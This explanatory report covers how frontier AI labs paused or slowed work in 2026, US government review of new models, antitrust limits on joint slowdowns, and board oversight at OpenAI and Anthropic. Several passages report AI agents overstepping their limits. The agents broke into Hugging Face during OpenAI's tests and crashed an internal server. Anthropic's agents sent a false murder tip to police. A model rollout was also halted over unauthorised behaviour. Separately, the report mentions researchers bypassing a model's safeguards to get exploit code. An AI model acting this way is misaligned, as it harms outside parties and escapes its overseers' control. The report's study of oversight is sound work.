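To use this clause, OpenAI requires itself to confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which applied even if a competitor was only about to cross a threshold.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, said the company would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In its own framework that month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the highest level of risk if the company could not reduce that risk.

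OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their promises conditional on competitors about a year before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in version 3.0, so the withdrawal cannot have prompted those changes. Anthropic's exception of October 2024 came before both and may have served as a model. When several companies have such clauses, one careless release can give all of them grounds to relax their safeguards. OpenAI tries to prevent this by requiring that an adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

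## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key company, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading lab announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he was describing the company's plans rather than accepting the request. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

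In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that 2023 was too early to slow AI development. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone well, he says, so extra time to study them would have taught researchers little about later dangers. He thinks today's models are capable enough for such research and that labs should now slow down. OpenAI had already stopped some of its training when the essay appeared in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed a large training run that autumn.

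### OpenAI's halts after July

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI halted any work in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some of this work soon resumed through a more restricted route, and staff reviewed the rest case by case. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. In RL, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so it has many chances to act in ways nobody intended. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its training environments, tested them by attacking them, and began monitoring more of its runs.

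On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspended all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The company therefore did what its framework required, although this hindered some of its research. A week later Anthropic said it need not pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

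OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run but continued smaller ones, partly to test the new safeguards. It restarted the large run on August 28. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra and confirmed that the model was critical (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). This release did not have to wait for the large run, which was for later versions.

OpenAI alone decided when to stop, which protections were adequate and when to restart. Its August statement said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, but gave outsiders no way to check these decisions. Caution also served the company's own interests, because another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. These halts are therefore better evidence that a lab will stop after a public accident than that it will stop to protect people outside it.

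The new monitoring may burden OpenAI more than the pause did. The company estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. On a fixed computing budget for that work, monitoring would take a sixth of the total, or about two months' worth each year.

Eleven days after OpenAI first reported that a model might be critical, it said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI wanted the new rules to cover training as well as release, which would make the framework stronger. But the rewrite also gave it a chance to soften a requirement that had just slowed its research.

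On September 28 OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier RL run. It described matching the rigour of documentation in aviation or nuclear power as a distant aim. Holding back a release only partly protects the public, since the July attack came from models OpenAI was running in its own tests.

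### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. No security incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei wanted better security and better alignment, meaning a model that more reliably behaves as people intend, and he said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The announcement came nine months after the company withdrew its promise to pause, and no published rule appears to have required the delay.

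Smaller research projects continue. Amodei accepts that they will make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. If the staff transfers last beyond January, they may slow Anthropic more than the delay.

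Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety, but some work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes a model both safer and more useful.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when the run starts. But the post also mentions some independent support for Amodei's account. In an October 26 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing, so Anthropic probably did move the run. The filing also came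 before the planned start, so Anthropic did not invent the delay in late November to explain a missed date. It could still have been behind schedule in October for other reasons.

### How long one lab can wait

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival kept working, a lab with a three-month lead would lose it after about two such delays. A third would put the lab behind, and it would lose customers, staff and influence over the industry. Each week of delay also means giving up more progress than it used to. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay would give up as much progress as a twelve-week delay did before.

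Safety research may need far more than six weeks. In his September essay, Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and six weeks is 6% to 12% of that time.

Anthropic has held back a model for longer. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Amodei said the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A lab that is ahead can therefore hold back a model for months, though Anthropic delayed a general release and could keep developing new models in the meantime.

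Neither company matched the other's pause. Anthropic saw no need to stop in August. According to UA.News, OpenAI replied to Amodei's November essay within hours with proposals for the industry, but did not offer a delay of its own.

More than 1,100 of the companies' employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 28 open letter urging the United States government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Managers at any one lab, by contrast, could have slowed only their own company. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) links the letter to that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

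### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

An agreement among competitors to slow down could break American antitrust law, even if they all wanted it for safety. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most obvious kinds, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without considering the companies' reasons. In other cases they weigh the effects on competition. A joint limit on how fast companies improve their products could look like a limit on output, because customers would get better models later than if the companies competed freely.

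Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe structures, and held that such arguments belonged before Congress. Companies can still slow down independently, and they can lobby together for a law that slows them all.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman had announced his agreement with Amodei and that Musk had also endorsed the call for a slowdown. The subscribers allege that such public support amounted to an illegal agreement. They would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since rivals can share an opinion without making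 a deal. That is harder to prove because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped different work at different times.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

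With guidance, companies would know which agreements regulators would not challenge, but the guidance would not bind the courts or stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers, who can claim three times their losses. Congress could block such lawsuits with an exemption, but companies might then use safety talks as cover for discussing prices or customers. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results or ways to contain agents, since each company could still set its own pace. It would protect companies much less if they agreed to limit their pace. If a law imposed the limit, they would not need to agree on one.

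### Proposals to bind every lab

Amodei wants such a law and describes voluntary measures as insufficient. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His proposal includes risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the labs and two direct limits on speed.

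One proposal is a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. If each model had to build its successor, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, however quickly AI did the work. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would allow up to 26. A lab could partly avoid the limit by continuing its research with an older model.

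Amodei would also let a regulator block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. He prefers this to limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. A computing limit would be easier to check, but a lab could still make its models more dangerous by finding better training methods.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported combining joint action by labs with government measures to change the labs' incentives. In OpenAI's November reply to Amodei, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed adjustable limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. A company would have to show that it had controlled the risks at one level of capability before moving to the next, starting by showing that people could monitor and understand what the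 model was doing. But according to UA.News, Altman and Brockman did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They suggested measuring a model's intelligence by perplexity, which indicates how well the model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of danger, because a model can learn to hack in later training without becoming much better at predicting ordinary text.

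### Objections to slowing down

Some critics think the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of this since 2025. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas this debate is public. The effect on competition would depend on what the law requires. Expensive tests would favour companies that can afford them, but a waiting period for the most powerful models would give smaller rivals time to catch up.

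Amodei's September call was also seen by some as marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much damage. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the announcement caused.

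Another objection is that slowing down would help China. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Anthropic's delay alone hardly reduces that lead while other American labs keep working, but a law that slowed all of them could. If a 90-day wait stopped all American progress and Chinese labs kept going, two such waits would use up a six-month lead.

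Amodei would use export controls on chips to preserve America's AI lead over China, and thezvi thinks that lead is larger than Amodei believes. China may not welcome an American slowdown. According to Alberto, the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Other critics want far more than a short pause. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that researchers would need many years to make the risk very small. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, Lifland and his colleagues think the United States probably needs a deal with China. They would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined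 to race, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. They disagree with Amodei mainly over how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. Limits within the United States might work if that takes a year or two, but almost certainly not if it takes ten.

Musk expects companies to withhold new abilities from the public but not to slow their research. That would reduce misuse by customers, but labs would still test ever more capable models internally. It would also make rivals' progress harder to observe, which makes mutual restraint more difficult in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Nick Mo, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says criminals already use freely available models with similar hacking abilities. If so, holding back one company's model would do little to prevent attacks by people, though it could still prevent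 accidents in that company's own tests.

### What the pauses did to releases

The companies continued to release powerful models throughout the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Suspends some work on Astra | |
| August 28 | Restarts its largest RL run | |
| September 3 | Releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| September 22 | | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September 28 | Halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | |
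| November 9 | | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| November 30 | | Announces the delay to pretraining |

GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced that it might be critical, so the finding did not lead to a long delay. Without the two-week RL pause, OpenAI might have released the model around August 20. But OpenAI also had to build stronger protections against cyber abuse first, and if these took longer than the training, the pause may not have delayed the release at all. OpenAI showed restraint more clearly in September, when it halted a rollout that was already under way. Even so, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by the end of November.

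Anthropic's autumn releases provide almost no evidence about its delay. The company had trained those models before the new run was due to start, and a model that begins pretraining in January will take months to reach customers. Any effect on releases would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

A steady release pace would not prove that a pause had no effect. If a lab had been releasing a model every ten weeks, and faster research would have cut the gap to eight, a two-week pause would keep it at ten. The lab would have given up a fifth of its potential releases. A longer gap would be just as ambiguous, because a lab can be late for technical reasons and describe the delay as caution. An outsider would need the lab's earlier training plans and its records of computer use to tell the difference.

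## US government review of new AI models without a licensing law

No US law requires AI companies to get a licence before releasing a model. But in 2026 federal officials influenced which models the public could use and when, usually by asking companies to cooperate and once by using an export law. The two methods are hard to separate, because a company may agree to a request if it expects to be ordered to comply after refusing.

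### What Executive Order 14409 asks of companies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and breaks codes, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground alone, because the test covers only cyber capabilities.

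The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building qualified, and could then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Officials would help choose these partners, whose early access was partly meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public might wait longer than 30 days, because the partners would get the model first. The order does not require a developer to wait for approval.

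The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for requiring a licence, but the order does not stop them from using another law, and it leaves agencies' existing powers intact.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it did not have to rely on developers volunteering.

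### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government directive on June 12 to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

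The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If so, removing Fable did little to stop attackers, who could use another model. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

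The directive was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately impose an export licence requirement on one company without the usual public comment period, as Lawfare explains. Anthropic disputed the decision but complied, because wilful breaches of the export rules can bring long prison sentences.

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers found some factual basis for the second ground, given the models' reported ability to support attacks,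 but they knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had not treated remote access to cloud software as an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user never sees the model's weights or source code. The department could reply that foreign labs can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because, under the export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code.

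A customer with staff in Canada sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded the department's legal authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to do so.

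The department eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became available again on July 1, 19 days after the letter. Neither side appears to have published a formal settlement. Anthropic called the outcome a "constructive resolution", while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

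Anthropic's one technical change was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for tests. Some of these promises continued nearly two years of work with federal agencies.

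The letter clearly restrained Anthropic, which withdrew a product it considered safe and said so publicly. There is much less evidence that the public became safer. The classifier closed one gap, but Anthropic would probably have closed it without taking the model offline. The law used was also a poor match for the danger, because if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable while the company's own foreign engineers lost access.

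### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. At the government's request, the company gave it first to a small group of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared customers' names with officials, who gave feedback. OpenAI called its participation voluntary, but in its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making this kind of government process the long-term default, saying that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

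OpenAI did not cite any law that required the limit. The voluntary framework under the June order did not exist yet, and the order would not have let officials insist on a list of customers. Officials did have the power they had just used against Anthropic. If a short limited release would cost a lab $50 million and a shutdown $500 million, the lab would do better to accept the limited release if it thought refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 10 percentage points. Doubts about the export law would weaken this threat only slightly, since a lab that eventually won in court would still have lost weeks of sales.

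Still, fear of an order may not explain OpenAI's decision. In the first week of June, before Anthropic received its letter, OpenAI said it would comply with the executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Letting officials examine a model concedes less than letting them comment on its customers, but OpenAI also had its own reason to start slowly. It believed Sol was below the "critical" cyber level in its safety framework, but acknowledged that tests could not capture every way people might use the model.

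OpenAI changed who could use Sol and when, but there is no sign that it altered the model or its safeguards at the government's request. The restricted release lasted about two weeks. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch, so if it would have waited for those tests anyway, the request delayed the launch only slightly.

Critics objected more to the lack of rules than to the delay. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab said the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour one company over another, and the other would have no clear way to challenge the decision. A licensing law would at least have to state who decides and on what grounds.

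### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told Semafor. On August 4, officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at a White House meeting. The companies agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). But three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House still had not published it on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

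Outsiders therefore know about the framework only through people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Nolan reports that it applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the meeting said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers may submit a model for review by officials from several agencies for up to 30 days before release. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it.

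This last condition addresses a gap, since a lab can run a dangerous model internally without selling it. But officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready to launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing, so such a review would probably have come too late to prevent the attack.

The framework also appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. Review before release would be especially valuable for these models, because a developer cannot take back copies that other people have made. However, many of the most capable ones come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which would have little reason to hand them to the NSA. American developers of open models, by contrast, worried that customers would prefer rival products with the government's approval.

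In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, allow release once the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific law, and give developers written reasons and an appeal. Defenders of secrecy can argue that publishing the tests would show attackers what the government fears most and help developers train their models to pass. De Mooy accepts that officials should keep some technical details classified, but she points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret.

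She also wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long each review took and what they decided. Without them, nobody outside the process can tell whether the review has made any model safer, or distinguish a company that fixed a serious flaw at the NSA's suggestion from one that waited 30 days and changed nothing.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Eight weeks after the August meeting, the White House produced a document that the public could read. Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. The other signatories were Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and, for the AI developers, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The accord is 308 words long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech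 czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four undertakings, under which each company must:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
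- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the process and receive reports from these teams and auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It includes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and does not name the auditors or set technical standards for them, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, but they set no date.

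Supporters see the lack of detail as an advantage. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that detailed safety rules can become too prescriptive and hold back innovation, whereas companies and auditors can adapt as models change. It also welcomes companies' freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence, and expects this to avoid the usual problems of licensing. After an accident, the audits could help a court decide whether the company had been careless or had missed a danger that nobody in the industry had recognised.

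The analysis also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could enforce the accord. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. If a signatory claimed that an outside auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, because the accord does not define the word. A company could also openly withdraw its promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

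The FTC's willingness to act is uncertain too. After the signing, the agency announced an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. But Trump has put the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on a "Super Intelligence Force" meant to keep the United States dominant in AI. An official with both jobs may hesitate to bring a case that would slow an American company.

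Critics focus on the auditors. A company that finds one auditor too strict can hire another, and none of the four commitments requires it to publish the results. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, told the Associated Press that both internal teams and hired evaluators could come under undue pressure. Under the accord, a company designs its own controls and chooses who audits them. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply accounting standards that their clients did not write.

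Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that self-regulation had consistently failed and that the pledges under President Biden at least contained specific guidelines for testing. The evidence is too weak to confirm that those earlier pledges failed.

It is also too early to say whether the accord has changed what companies do. In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Google described the testing it already did. Nvidia and xAI's parent company did not respond to the Associated Press. The same month, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a murder to a police website, and the White House responded that notifying the government was "not optional". The White House did not say how it would monitor whether companies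 followed the accord.

A draft bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress would give auditors and the government clearer powers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Labs could still pay their evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers to it within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, Fable would have fallen far short of that standard. But a government that waited for such proof might act too late in a real emergency.

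### A reported request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. A pause would go further than the June order, which concerns access to models before release, because it would stop work that might never become a product.

In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies announced restrictions but no pause. A request has no legal force, so they could decline it, but they could not rule out a later order.

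## Boards, outside evaluators and investors at frontier AI labs

A university committee can stop a study, and a public funder can refuse to pay for it. The nearest equivalents at a frontier AI lab are directors who can overrule management, outside evaluators who can publish what they find, and the investors and customers who fund the lab. Stem cell scientists who lost federal funding eventually found other sponsors, which suggests that each of these groups will restrain a lab only if it wants to and the lab cannot easily replace it.

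### The powers of OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 they allowed it to form a for-profit company, OpenAI Group, under conditions described in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, was to own about a quarter of the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Special shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

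When those directors decide on safety or security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The foundation could give up control of the company, but it must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to do so.

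Formally, the committee has as much power to stop a release as an IRB has to stop a study. It also has legal backing, because a San Francisco court can settle disputes over the California agreement and Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. The people who would bear a shared risk therefore have an official who can act for them.

However, the committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, while the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI's own tests. Under a separate contract, the company needs the committee's approval for its actions on safety and security, which might include such tests. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how broadly it interprets that requirement.

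### Whether the committee has stopped a model

At the time of the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not say whether it had ever halted a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*

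Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions before final review had delayed other models. He said the company had not resisted.

Kolter's testimony is the clearest evidence that a board committee has delayed frontier models. He had an interest in showing that his committee mattered, but he was testifying in court. The public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. If the delays lasted a few days, OpenAI gave up little. A delay of several months while a rival launched a competing model would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

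Staff can hold back a model too. When OpenAI held off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The committee may have taken part in the decision, but Jain's statement is better evidence of review by staff than by the committee.

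The committee can act only on what it learns. Not For Private Gain reports that on June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to one of the company's tests but advised that it did not have to be stopped. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but by September it had not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

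OpenAI's previous board had a similar problem. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that its members were not confident that they were informed, according to Courthouse News. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not make his removal last. Delaying one model should be easier, since employees are less likely to revolt over it.

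### Who sits on the committee

OpenAI put Altman on its safety committee when it created the committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), but he had left by September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Kolter does not sit on the company's board, but nine of the foundation's eleven directors do, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

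The foundation also gains when the company does. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it had planned to spend in a year. The rule against considering shareholders' interests should stop directors from weighing this loss, but nobody can inspect their motives.

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. A funder such as the NIH at least employs officials to read proposals.

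In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. At least one committee member therefore wants more restraint than the industry has shown, although the committee requested both of its known delays before he joined.

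The attorneys general can put pressure on the foundation if it fails to restrain the company. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, every quarter. In September, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over the July attack, the Los Angeles Times reports, but the California Department of Justice alleges that the company responded with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta's lawsuit names the foundation as a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to oversee.

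### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that the members of its trust would eventually choose a majority of the company's directors. Their independence was to come from having no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would lose no money if a delay reduced the share price. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the members' consent, so the trust was better protected from managers than from investors.

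Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly through the directors it selects. Its say over risk reports comes only from Anthropic's safety policy, which the company revised repeatedly in 2026.

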